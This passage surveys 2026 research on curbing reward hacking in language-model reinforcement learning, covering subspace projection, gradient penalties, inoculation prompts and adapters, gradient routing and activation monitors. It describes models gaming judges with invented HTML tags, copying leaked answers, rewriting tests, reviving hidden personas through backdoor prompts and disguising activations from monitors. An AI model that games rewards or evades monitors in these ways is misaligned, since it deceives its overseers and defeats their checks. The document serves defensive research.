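Yang and colleagues also took a single update from a different model and varied how much of it lay in the main pretrained directions, keeping its size fixed in every layer. Accuracy fell as that share grew, and adding a component from a random subspace did much less harm. So in their setting, the choice of subspace matters apart from its effect on the update's rank or size. None of their runs had a deliberate loophole, so it remains unknown whether directions from clean training have a similar advantage against a hack.

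Their method constrains both sides of each matrix, which worked better than constraining only the outputs (73.5%) or only the inputs (73.6%). In the three-by-three example, a two-sided version of the trusted projection would also remove the surviving 0.75. Clean training never used the third input, so projecting onto the input directions it did use would remove the whole third column. But this would shrink the adapter again, from $K$ numbers per input to $K^2$ numbers in total, and it might remove legitimate uses of inputs that a short clean run did not need.

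#### What a narrow subspace gives up

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) provides some support for training in a narrow subspace. Ye, Dang and colleagues replaced the accumulated weight change with its largest singular component every ten steps of GRPO. The model earned clearly less reward during training than under ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Part of what ordinary training learned therefore raised the reward without improving performance on new problems. A defence against reward hacking should remove this kind of learning, although their task had no deliberate loophole.

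In a separate test, the researchers kept only the largest component of a finished model's weight change, and this usually hurt performance outside maths. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety benchmark and from 52.9 to 49.6 on a test of general knowledge. Most of the other models they tested also got worse. Measuring the true reward on maths problems would not reveal this kind of damage.

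### Penalising large gradients instead

Gradient regularization needs no clean data or examples of hacks. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. This steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. They argue that the true reward should be similar for similar answers, so a training reward that jumps sharply between two nearly identical answers is probably wrong about at least one.

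Computing the penalty exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it from a second gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current parameters $\theta$, and $g_+$ the gradient at the nearby point $\theta + \varepsilon g$. The update uses

$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_+ - g),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma = \varepsilon$, this reduces to $g_+$, which is almost the update of sharpness-aware minimisation, an older method from supervised learning. That method also takes a small step uphill and uses the gradient it finds there, but it fixes the length of the step. Gradient regularization can therefore be seen as a version of sharpness-aware training with an adjustable strength.

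Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularization on school maths problems with a small language model as the judge. Without regularization, the trained models learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the length of the gradient rose as the hacking began. The true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Computing the second gradient raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set of runs, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

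These results are stronger than those for trusted directions, but they concern a different kind of hack. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour optima that are flat but wrong, and copying a leaked answer seems to be one. Once the model always copies, all advantages are zero, so the gradient is too. A model that solves half of its problems without copying still has a sizeable gradient, so the penalty would favour the hack. The penalty might still slow the shift from solving to copying, since the gradient is likely to be large while a group contains both successful copies and failed attempts.

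## June 2026: a frozen adapter that already holds the undesired behaviour

Projection and gradient regularization restrict how the weights can respond to a reward. Another family of methods uses a temporary addition to make the undesired behaviour so likely during training that the deployed parameters have little left to learn. The developer removes the addition before deployment. Suppose the model gives a bad answer in a training example a probability of 1%. If we treat the answer as a single choice, the gradient on the model's score for it is one minus that probability, or 0.99. If the temporary addition raises the probability to 90%, the gradient falls to 0.10, and the example changes the weights about a tenth as much.

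### Prompts and steering vectors

The temporary part can be a single sentence. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed this in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. In Anthropic's example, a dataset contains code that hacks test cases, and the developer adds an instruction encouraging hacking to every training prompt. The deployed model never receives that instruction. Wichers and colleagues point out that developers can compare candidate prompts without a training run for each, because prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards.

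Preventative steering uses a vector instead of a sentence. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe it as replacing a layer's output $h$ during training with

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v .$$

Here $v$ is the model's average activation on answers that show the trait minus its average on answers that show the opposite, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength.

Both methods can also suppress things the developer wants. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written in capital letters, where the capitals stood for a harmless habit worth learning. They chose the strength of each method so that the model would still learn about half of the habit:

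| Training | "Evil" score (0–100) | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Stronger settings removed nearly all of the malice, but they also blocked the capitals.

The two methods work somewhat differently. The prompts lowered the training loss and brought the gradient along the "evil" direction close to zero, which fits with the model having less to learn. Steering reversed the gradient along that direction and could raise the loss, so it also seems to push against the trait.

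The best-known result for inoculation prompting comes from reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it in a production setting and reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The figure therefore measures how much less the bad behaviour spread beyond reward hacking, and the model could still learn to hack.

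### Surprising backdoors

A model may also learn from a prompt when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they then tested it with harmless prompts, such as one that describes the model as truth-seeking, it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

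Prompts that elicit an undesired trait without asking for it are known as surprising backdoors. They can elicit the trait more often than it would appear after ordinary training. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the training data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After ordinary training, 31% of answers gave the model's name as Hitler. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave that name without the inoculation prompt, but nearly every answer did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona in many answers. The size of the problem is hard to predict, because a differently worded inoculation prompt left a backdoor that only very similar prompts triggered. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found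 that the prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly produce internal activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, which offers a partial guide.

These experiments used supervised training, mostly on answers the model had not generated itself. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the exact inoculation prompt elicited misalignment in 11.6% of answers instead of 21.6%, and related prompts elicited none.

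Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the apparent suppression is this kind of conditional learning. In some of their seven setups, training with an irrelevant sentence in the prompts also kept traits from appearing when the sentence was removed. Fixed inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait too. Using thousands of rephrasings instead could restore it, but this usually restored the unwanted trait as well. Conditional learning is probably not the whole explanation, since neutral prompts in Grant and colleagues' experiments left 95% of the "evil" score in place.

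A prompt also works only if the model can and will follow it, and in reinforcement learning the prompt can lead the model to try more of the undesired strategies.

### From a prompt to an adapter

An adapter avoids the first of these drawbacks, because a developer can train a behaviour into it that no prompt would elicit. Zhou, Lu and colleagues did this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2024), before the term "inoculation prompting" existed. They trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful answers, attached it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tuned the model's own weights while the adapter stayed frozen. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples, 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst possible harmfulness score. When the adapter was attached during training and removed afterwards, none did. The model could still learn a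 new task, memorising invented biographies, from a mixture that included the harmful data.

A frozen adapter can become outdated as the weights around it change. To prepare their adapter for such changes, Zhou and colleagues briefly trained the model on harmful data while they were still training the adapter. It still protected the model less well when they later fine-tuned at five times the usual learning rate. An adapter prepared at that higher rate did work.

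Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, developed the idea further in June 2026, with two LoRA adapters and three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter, $B_Q A_Q$, on data that shows only the undesired trait.
2. Freeze it, attach a new task adapter, $B_S A_S$, and train the task adapter on data that shows both the desired and the undesired trait.
3. Delete the inoculation adapter and deploy only the task adapter.

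Both adapters are active during the second step, as in the split between shared and quarantine parameters, but training updates only $A_S$ and $B_S$. No monitor has to label the task data, but the developer needs separate examples of the undesired trait, which can come from unrelated conversations. In six setups, adapters trained on such conversations suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on the task's own prompts.

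#### The gated variants

The basic method also weakens the desired trait, apparently because the task adapter learns to show it only when the inoculation adapter is present. Riché and colleagues therefore tried letting the model turn the inoculation adapter down when it isn't needed. In the gated version, its contribution for an input $x$ is

$$B_Q\,\bigl(g(x)\odot A_Q x\bigr), \qquad g(x)=\sigma(Cx+c).$$

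The function $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1 for each of the adapter's ranks, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate starts half open. Its parameters, $C$ and $c$, learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter so the gate can settle first.

The complementary-gated version also turns down the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter is active:

$$B_Q\,\bigl(g(x)\odot A_Q x\bigr) + B_S\,\bigl((1-g(x))\odot A_S x\bigr).$$

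If a gate's value is 0.9, that component of the task adapter contributes a tenth of its normal amount and its gradient shrinks accordingly. The trained gate in the gridworld worked in much the same way. After training, the developer deletes the gates, which returns the task adapter to full strength. The adapter then has more influence than it had in training, which may account for some of the trait it retains.

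### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues tested the three versions on five model families:

| Model | Trait to learn | Trait to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
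| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base model | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

On average, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the undesired trait but retained less of the desired one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version retained about as much of the desired trait as steering and suppressed the undesired one more. The complementary-gated version retained about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed about as much as steering. In three of the nine setups, its answers were less coherent than those produced after training on clean data.

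The confidence intervals are wide and the results vary a lot between setups, so the size of any improvement over prompting or steering is uncertain. Riché and colleagues designed the last three setups to be hard for prompts, which favours the adapters. But in the four misalignment setups they gave prompting and steering an advantage by using the best of three attempts, while each inoculation adapter was the first one they trained.

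A KL penalty gave one of the best trade-offs in Azarbal and colleagues' medical-advice experiment but came last among the baselines here. Riché and colleagues' plausible explanation is that limiting all generalisation looks good in the medical experiment but not here, where the desired trait has to generalise too. A defence against reward hacking must also allow this, because the developer wants the coding skill to carry over to new problems.

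Control runs suggest the content of the adapter matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the desired and undesired traits, which looks like the conditional learning that irrelevant prompts can cause.

#### French in cipher

The cipher test is the most striking because it separates two abilities that always appear together in the task data. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places, the second by 8, the third by 9, and so on up to 20, after which the shift returns to zero. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Llama-3.1-70B trained on 50,000 French answers written this way, with no French words in plain text.

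Explaining the rule in a prompt did not help because the model could not follow it. With any of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. The inoculation adapter supplied the encoding, which apparently left the task adapter to learn the choice of language. However, even after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's decoded French scored only a little above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had only begun to master the cipher, so the test shows that an adapter can keep out a skill in its early stages.

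#### Fewer backdoors

Riché and colleagues looked for surprising backdoors in three setups, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the task's subject. Inoculation prompting left strong backdoors. The basic adapter added no backdoors to those already in the original model. The gated version left a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated version left clearly visible ones in two setups, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

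This makes sense if the model learns to associate the trait with whatever accompanied it in training. A user can type something like an inoculation prompt, but cannot reattach a deleted adapter. But the task data may still contain other cues. An automated auditor also searched for prompts that elicit harm from the models trained with the basic and gated adapters, and found none that raised misalignment significantly above the original model's level. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. Directly requesting the undesired trait still worked, often better than on a model trained only on clean data.

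### What a frozen quarantine cannot follow

All nine setups use supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and none has reward hacking as the trait to avoid. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a post about the work, says that nobody has studied the effect on reinforcement learning and predicts that the adapter will distort exploration.

The reason is that an adapter can change which rollouts the model produces, whereas a supervised dataset stays the same. Suppose hacks earn a reward of 1, other answers earn 0, and the model hacks with probability $p$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average gradient on the model's score for hacking is $p(1-p)$. At a natural hack rate of 0.1%, this is about 0.001. An adapter that raises the rate to 50% increases the gradient to 0.25, so the shared parameters start learning the hack sooner, although they have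 less of it left to learn. An adapter that raises the rate to 99% reduces the gradient to about 0.01, but only one rollout in a hundred is an honest attempt that the model could learn the task from.

The developer also has to know what to put in the adapter. Alex Mallen makes this point about specific inoculation prompts, which assume that the developer knows how the model will hack. An adapter trained on tests that always return "true" might also cover deleting one constraint, if both hacks come from a general tendency to cheat. If it doesn't, the combined model still has to learn the new hack, and the shared parameters learn it in full, as they would without the adapter.

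Gradient routing differs because the quarantine keeps learning. In the earlier toy model of absorption, the quarantine supplied 0.64 of a feature whose correct strength was 1, and the shared parameters supplied 0.01. If the quarantine is frozen, the shared parameters must eventually supply the missing 0.36, which remains after the quarantine is removed. If both can learn, they grow by the same factor, and the shared part ends at only about 0.015. Riché and colleagues hope that whatever the task adapter learns in this way will depend on the inoculation adapter and stop working without it, but they have not tested this directly.

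One advantage of a frozen adapter is that it cannot absorb the skill the developer wants to keep. In a reply to a comment on the post, one of the researchers recalls that letting the inoculation adapter learn slowly in a single setup barely improved suppression and left the model with much less of the desired trait. Ward and colleagues later found that routing outperformed a frozen adapter on agentic coding data, though that comparison also used supervised fine-tuning.

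## Mid-2026: splitting LoRA updates without labelled hacks

Gradient routing needs something to flag the hacks, and an inoculation adapter needs examples of the undesired trait. In 2026 some researchers tried to avoid both requirements by using a model's own activations or gradients to divide each update between parameters the developer keeps and parameters that are later removed.

### Dividing each gradient by a known subspace

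In March 2026, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues pointed out in the post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that a reward constrains a model's behaviour much more tightly than its motivations, by which they mean high-level internal features that affect how a behaviour generalises. For example, a model that overwrites a test could earn the same reward whether it represents itself as helpful but confused or as having found an exploit. One remedy they list is activation capping, which stops activations from moving too far along chosen directions. They warn in a footnote that if training pushes hard against such a limit, it will eventually produce the behaviour in a form that the limit doesn't catch.

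A comment under the post proposed redirecting the push instead of blocking it. Suppose interpretability research has identified a subspace of activations linked to reward hacking. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span it. For a weight matrix $W$ that writes into those activations, the gradient splits into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{(I - UU^\top)\,G}_{\text{updates } W} \;+\; \underbrace{UU^\top G}_{\text{updates a removable LoRA}} .$$

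The developer can watch how fast the LoRA grows and which training environments make it grow. Those environments probably have loopholes. If the LoRA gets too large, the developer can stop, repair the environments and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or finish the run and discard the LoRA.

Both parts stay active during training, so the combined model can learn the hack as easily as before. The commenter argues that training therefore does not push the model towards hacks outside the subspace, as long as the LoRA has enough capacity.

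For a fixed subspace, though, the split has no effect on what the combined model learns. Write the LoRA as $UA$, with $U$ frozen and $A$ starting at zero. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the LoRA changes by $-\eta\,UU^\top G$ and $W$ by $-\eta\,(I-UU^\top)G$. These add up to $-\eta G$, the ordinary update, so the model follows exactly the path it would have followed without the split. If an ordinary run would change the starting weights $W_0$ by $\Delta W$, discarding the LoRA leaves

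$$W_0 + (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W .$$

A developer could get the same result (approximately, with Adam) by training normally and projecting the total change once at the end. Safe LoRA also projects finished weight changes, and it did poorly in both of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, although its subspace came from a different source. The advantage of splitting the updates is that the developer can trace growth in the suspect subspace to particular environments during the run.

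It also lets any part of the hack outside the subspace remain in the deployed weights. In the earlier three-by-three example with a leaked answer, suppose the third output is the suspect direction. The LoRA receives the 4 that connects the leaked answer to that output, but $W$ receives the 1 that connects it to the first output. The commenter left the experiments to others and suggested emergent misalignment as a first test.

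### Steering vectors as routers

The researcher wassname tested a coarser split, which assigns whole rollouts instead of parts of a gradient. The model is Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment, with a shared and a quarantine LoRA adapter on each adapted matrix. The router is a steering vector built from about 20 pairs of solutions, each pair containing a cheating and a clean answer. The model reads both answers, and the training code averages the differences between the resulting activations:

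$$v_{\text{hack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{hack}} - h_i^{\text{clean}}\right).$$

During reinforcement learning, the router scores each rollout by how far its activations point along this vector. Rollouts with high scores update only the quarantine adapter, and uncertain ones update both. The pairs are synthetic, so nobody has to label rollouts from the training run. The method also works with other quantities in place of the activations, such as each answer's gradient.

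wassname reasoned that such a router should make few false accusations, even if it misses many hacks. Absorption might take care of the missed hacks, but an honest solution that the router flags by mistake teaches only the quarantine adapter, and ablation then deletes what it taught. Earlier tests of routing varied the number of missing labels but not the number of false ones, so this requirement is an inference. Missed hacks have a cost of their own here. They update both adapters, while the ones the router catches update only one, so the missed kinds may become more likely faster.

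#### The vampire control

The original LeetCode runs were too slow for wassname's single graphics card. To shorten them from more than 40 hours to five, wassname added about four ready-made hacks from a teacher to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside about 28 of the model's own answers. Routing then appeared to work perfectly:

| Direction used by the router | Hack rate when deployed |
|---|---|
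| None (ordinary training) | 0.323 |
| Hack versus honest solution | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |

The placebo in the third row used a vector built from text about vampires and werewolves. That text has nothing to do with rewriting tests, but the vector suppressed hacking just as well.

The injected hacks explain this. They were off-policy, meaning that the model in training had not written them, while all the honest solutions and failed attempts were its own. A router could therefore separate hacks from the rest by detecting any difference between the teacher's text and the model's, and many directions capture such a difference. Injecting an equal number of honest solutions from the same teacher would have removed much of this advantage.

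Unlike the other two directions, the random direction lay outside the subspace that the adapter uses. If it had been the only control, the result would have looked like evidence that the hack vector mattered. The evaluation was also small. If it used one answer to each of its 32 prompts, 0.094 is three hacks, and a model with a true hack rate of 9% would produce none in 32 answers about one time in twenty.

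#### Scores on the model's own rollouts

wassname next ran the environment without injected hacks, saved the first checkpoint that produced both a hack and an honest solution, and measured how well various vectors could classify rollouts from that run. The score was

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R},$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of flagged rollouts that are really hacks, and $R$, the recall, is the share of hacks that the vector flags. The formula gives precision more weight. When $P$ and $R$ are equal, the score equals both.

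| Where the vector comes from | Vampires versus werewolves | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations between layers | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter ($Ax$) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output ($BAx$) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The best vector made without labels scored 0.45. If its precision and recall were equal, it would catch fewer than half of the hacks, and more than half of its flags would be false. Pairs written by the model beat the placebo at every site, so these vectors seem to contain some information about hacking. Hand-written pairs did worse than the placebo when wassname used gradients. Full training runs then confirmed that the vectors were too imprecise to serve as routers.

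The last column uses vectors from rollouts with true labels, and even there the best score was 0.69. wassname takes this as a limit on what a single steering vector can do. A linear classifier trained directly to separate the groups might do better, because these vectors are differences between group averages, scaled by their variability. At the adapter output, the vector from true labels scored 0.30, well below the 0.45 for the vector from the model's own pairs. Inside the adapter, the two scored about the same.

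### Letting the starting values do the routing

The second approach has no router, so both adapters receive ordinary updates from every rollout. Only their starting values differ. If one adapter starts out aligned with the hack, the hack's gradients may go mainly to that adapter and absorption may keep them there.

PiSSA, an alternative to LoRA's usual starting values, derives them from the pretrained weights. It takes the $r$ largest singular components of $W$, with output directions $U_r$, sizes $\Sigma_r$ and input directions $V_r$, and sets

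$$B_0 = U_r\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A_0 = \Sigma_r^{1/2}\,V_r^\top .$$

Training then begins by adjusting the directions the matrix already uses most. CorDA also takes the task into account by running sample data through the model and computing the covariance matrix $C$ of the layer's inputs. It decomposes $WC$ instead of $W$, which gives more weight to the directions those inputs occupy, then multiplies the input side by $C^{-1}$ to undo the scaling.

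In wassname's signed version of CorDA, the hack-minus-clean direction seeds the quarantine adapter, and the same direction with the opposite sign seeds the shared one. The adapters do not start at zero, so ablation means returning the quarantine adapter to its starting values. In the earlier notation, the weights in training are

$$W + \left(B_S A_S - B_{S,0}A_{S,0}\right) + \left(B_Q A_Q - B_{Q,0}A_{Q,0}\right),$$

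and ablation removes the last bracket.

After 30 steps with no injected hacks, the model cheated on 52.9% of held-out problems with both adapters active. Ablation reduced this to 19.5%, a relative drop of 63%, and the ablated model solved 17.2% of the problems without cheating. wassname knows of no earlier attempt to direct absorption through initialisation alone.

#### The reversed-sign control

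If the starting directions caused this reduction, swapping them should put the hack in the shared adapter, where ablation cannot remove it. With the signs reversed, the ablated model cheated on 22% of problems and solved 15%. Both results are slightly worse, which wassname interprets as some effect of the sign. But reliably distinguishing hack rates of 19.5% and 22% would take around 2,000 answers from each model, and the evaluations used 32 prompts.

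There is also a mathematical reason to expect little difference. In the toy model of absorption, each adapter is a product $ab$, and a small training step changes that product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$. Changing the sign of $a$ leaves this sum unchanged. The same holds for full adapters: if two of them differ only in the sign of $A$, a small step changes their products $BA$ equally. Two such adapters would learn the hack at the same initial rate. (The argument fails if the signed method also gives the adapters different directions, rather than one direction with two signs.)

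Deleting one of two adapters can reduce hacking considerably even if both have learned the same thing. According to *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, a model card from wassname's project, the default starting checkpoint hacked in about 6.6% of its training rollouts. An increase from 6.6% to 52.9% raises the log-odds from −2.65 to 0.12. If each adapter supplied half of that increase, deleting either one would leave log-odds of −1.27, or a hack rate of 22%. The card also reports a hack rate near zero on held-out problems, and starting from 1% instead gives about 10% after deletion. The observed 19.5% lies between these two estimates, so it could occur without any separation between the adapters.

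A better control would give both adapters a standard initialisation, train them together, and delete one. None of wassname's comparison runs did this. The runs with plain PiSSA or CorDA kept the whole adapter at deployment, so they show only that those initialisations do not prevent hacking by themselves.

The runs were also short, at thirty steps of about 32 rollouts, or fewer than 1,000 answers. In *Steering RL Training*, the hack took 80 to 100 larger steps to emerge. wassname's warm start skips most of that period, but anything the model learned before the checkpoint is in frozen weights that ablation cannot change. The project's records are also inconsistent about the starting point. The card for a later checkpoint, *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, lists it as the starting model, with a hack rate of about 9%. According to the first card, that later checkpoint hacks about 84% of the time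 when deployed and is too saturated to start from. The two rates may come from different kinds of measurement.

### What gradients and activations reveal elsewhere

Other researchers have extracted much stronger signals of hacking from inside a model. They mostly learned those signals from the model's real behaviour rather than from a few invented examples.

#### Gradient Fingerprints

Gradient Fingerprints (Wang, Pham and colleagues, April 2026) clusters the model's latest rollouts into two groups by their gradients. It doesn't need labelled hacks beforehand, but someone must still read a few responses from each group to recognise which group contains the hacks.

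The method has an F1 score of around 80%, but its groups are less reliable early in training. Wang, Pham and colleagues checked the groups' composition with the same kind of wrong hints that they used to measure true accuracy. On maths problems, only 64% of the responses in the "hacking" group were hacks at step 5, rising to about 95% at step 20. A router that used these groups early on would send many honest solutions to the quarantine.

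On code, about 91% of the responses in the "hacking" group were hacks throughout, but so were more than 40% of those in the other group. The inspector, GPT-5.3, labelled nearly all of the sampled responses in the other group honest. Routing would depend on absorption to keep those hacks out of the shared parameters.

They used the method as a filter rather than a router. Starting from a model that had begun to cheat, they sampled new answers, kept the correct ones, discarded those that looked like hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the remainder:

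| True accuracy | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning after the gradient filter | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Selecting answers by their gradients clearly beat selecting them at random, and recovered part of the skill a model would have gained by training without the loophole. The filtered models still fell well short of the last row. The test sets were small, with 440 maths and 271 coding problems.

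Scoring reportedly takes 2.8 minutes per response, so scoring a batch of 32 one at a time would take about an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning already computes gradients for its rollouts, so a training program that kept each rollout's gradient separate could perhaps save much of this time.

It remains unclear whether gradients or activations are better for detecting hacks. On maths, Wang, Pham and colleagues found that, at most checkpoints, gradient clusters beat activation clusters and a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. wassname found the opposite using vectors built from true labels, where activations scored 0.69 and gradients 0.57.

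#### Steering with labelled rollouts

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations earlier than in its final output. The monitor uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. It then passes these features to simple classifiers. The evidence comes from one benchmark and a few model families.

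In October 2026, Meek, Cox and colleagues built a vector much like wassname's, but from labelled rollouts (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*). They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. Another language model labelled sentences in the transcripts as planning a hack or declining to hack. From 24 training rollouts, Meek and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of sentence, the difference between its activations and those in the rest of the same rollout. They then subtracted the direction for declining from the direction for hacking to get the vector.

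That subtraction removes something the two kinds of sentence share. The two directions had a cosine of 0.35, apparently because both kinds tend to occur when the model is about to stop reasoning and act. A vector from hacking sentences alone would partly detect that the model was about to act, whether or not it then hacked.

They used the vector $v$ to cap activations while the model was working on a task. If $p = v \cdot h$ is the component of an activation $h$ along the vector, capping replaces $h$ with

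$$h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,v .$$

Capping leaves activations below the threshold $\tau$ unchanged. It reduced the hack rate from 27% to between 0% and 10%, with lower thresholds giving lower rates. On uncorrupted versions of the tasks, the model solved 72% to 77% of the problems, compared with 75% without capping. Each rate comes from 60 runs, two for each of 30 tasks, so the small differences in solve rate could be due to chance, but a fall from 16 hacks to none is unlikely to be. Adding a fixed amount of the vector to every activation also reduced hacking on prompts in ordinary language, from 42% to 28%, so the direction is not entirely specific to code.

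A vector can work well enough for steering and still be poor for routing. Capping makes small corrections at individual tokens, so a false alarm may do little harm, whereas a false alarm in routing misassigns an entire rollout. Meek and colleagues found that the highest activation along the vector in a stretch of text predicted a coming hack better than the average did. A router that averaged activations over a whole solution would dilute those brief peaks.

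All of this took place after training, with the model's weights fixed. Meek and colleagues avoided training against their vector because capable models can learn to disguise their activations from a monitor. Routing removes the direct incentive to do so, since a flagged hack keeps its reward. But the activations can still drift as the adapters change, so a vector that detects hacks at the start of a run might need new labelled rollouts to keep detecting them.

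## October 2026: how GRAFT routes flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning

Neither steering vectors nor starting values reliably separated hacks from honest rollouts. Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), which Ward and colleagues introduced in October 2026, goes back to using a monitor, which may miss whole kinds of hack. A rollout that the monitor flags keeps its full reward but updates only the quarantine adapter, which the developer deletes after training.

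The mask alone would disturb GRPO by weakening the push towards detectable hacks, skewing the comparisons within each group, and interfering with how Adam scales the updates. It would also leave the model untrained in the form that the developer deploys. GRAFT includes a correction for each problem.

### Two adapters on a frozen model

With GRAFT's two adapters beside the frozen MLP, each layer computes

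$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + f_S(x) + f_Q(x), \qquad f(x) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr).$$

Here $f_S$ is the shared adapter and $f_Q$ the quarantine adapter, each with its own three matrices. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ both map the input to $n$ numbers, one per new neuron. SiLU is a smooth function that turns large negative numbers into roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so each number from $W_{\text{gate}}$ controls how much of the matching number from $W_{\text{up}}$ reaches $W_{\text{down}}$. $W_{\text{down}}$ converts the result into a change in the layer's output. The original MLP has the same form, so adding the two adapters is equivalent to widening it by $2n$ neurons.

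Ward and colleagues gave each adapter 64 neurons at each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Each adapter has 28.3 million parameters, and the two together are about 0.7% of the model's size. They also tried pairs of LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well.

Both adapters start with random values in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and zeros in $W_{\text{down}}$, so neither has any effect at first. They initially differ only in their random values, so any later specialization must come from how they are trained.

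### One training step

Each step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of target rollouts in the hackable environment, with both adapters on.
2. Sample a smaller batch of anchor rollouts in an environment without loopholes, with the quarantine adapter off.
3. Run the monitor on the target rollouts, which divides them into a flagged set $\mathcal F$ and an unflagged set $\mathcal U$.
4. Compute the advantages, leaving flagged rollouts out of each group's mean.
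5. Compute a separate gradient for each adapter, with flagged rollouts counting zero times for the shared one and twice for the quarantine.
6. Update both adapters with a modified version of Adam.

For a rollout with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\text{unflagged rewards in its group})}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all rewards in its group}) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the monitor flags the whole group, the mean covers every rollout. Anchor groups contain no flagged rollouts, so this is the ordinary GRPO formula for them.

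Let $s_i^S$ and $s_i^Q$ be the gradients of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the shared and quarantine parameters, $\mathcal A$ the set of anchor rollouts, and $N$ the total number of target and anchor rollouts. The two gradients are

$$g_S = \frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{i\in\mathcal U}\hat A_i s_i^S + 0\cdot\sum_{i\in\mathcal F}\hat A_i s_i^S + \sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\hat A_i s_i^S\Bigr],$$

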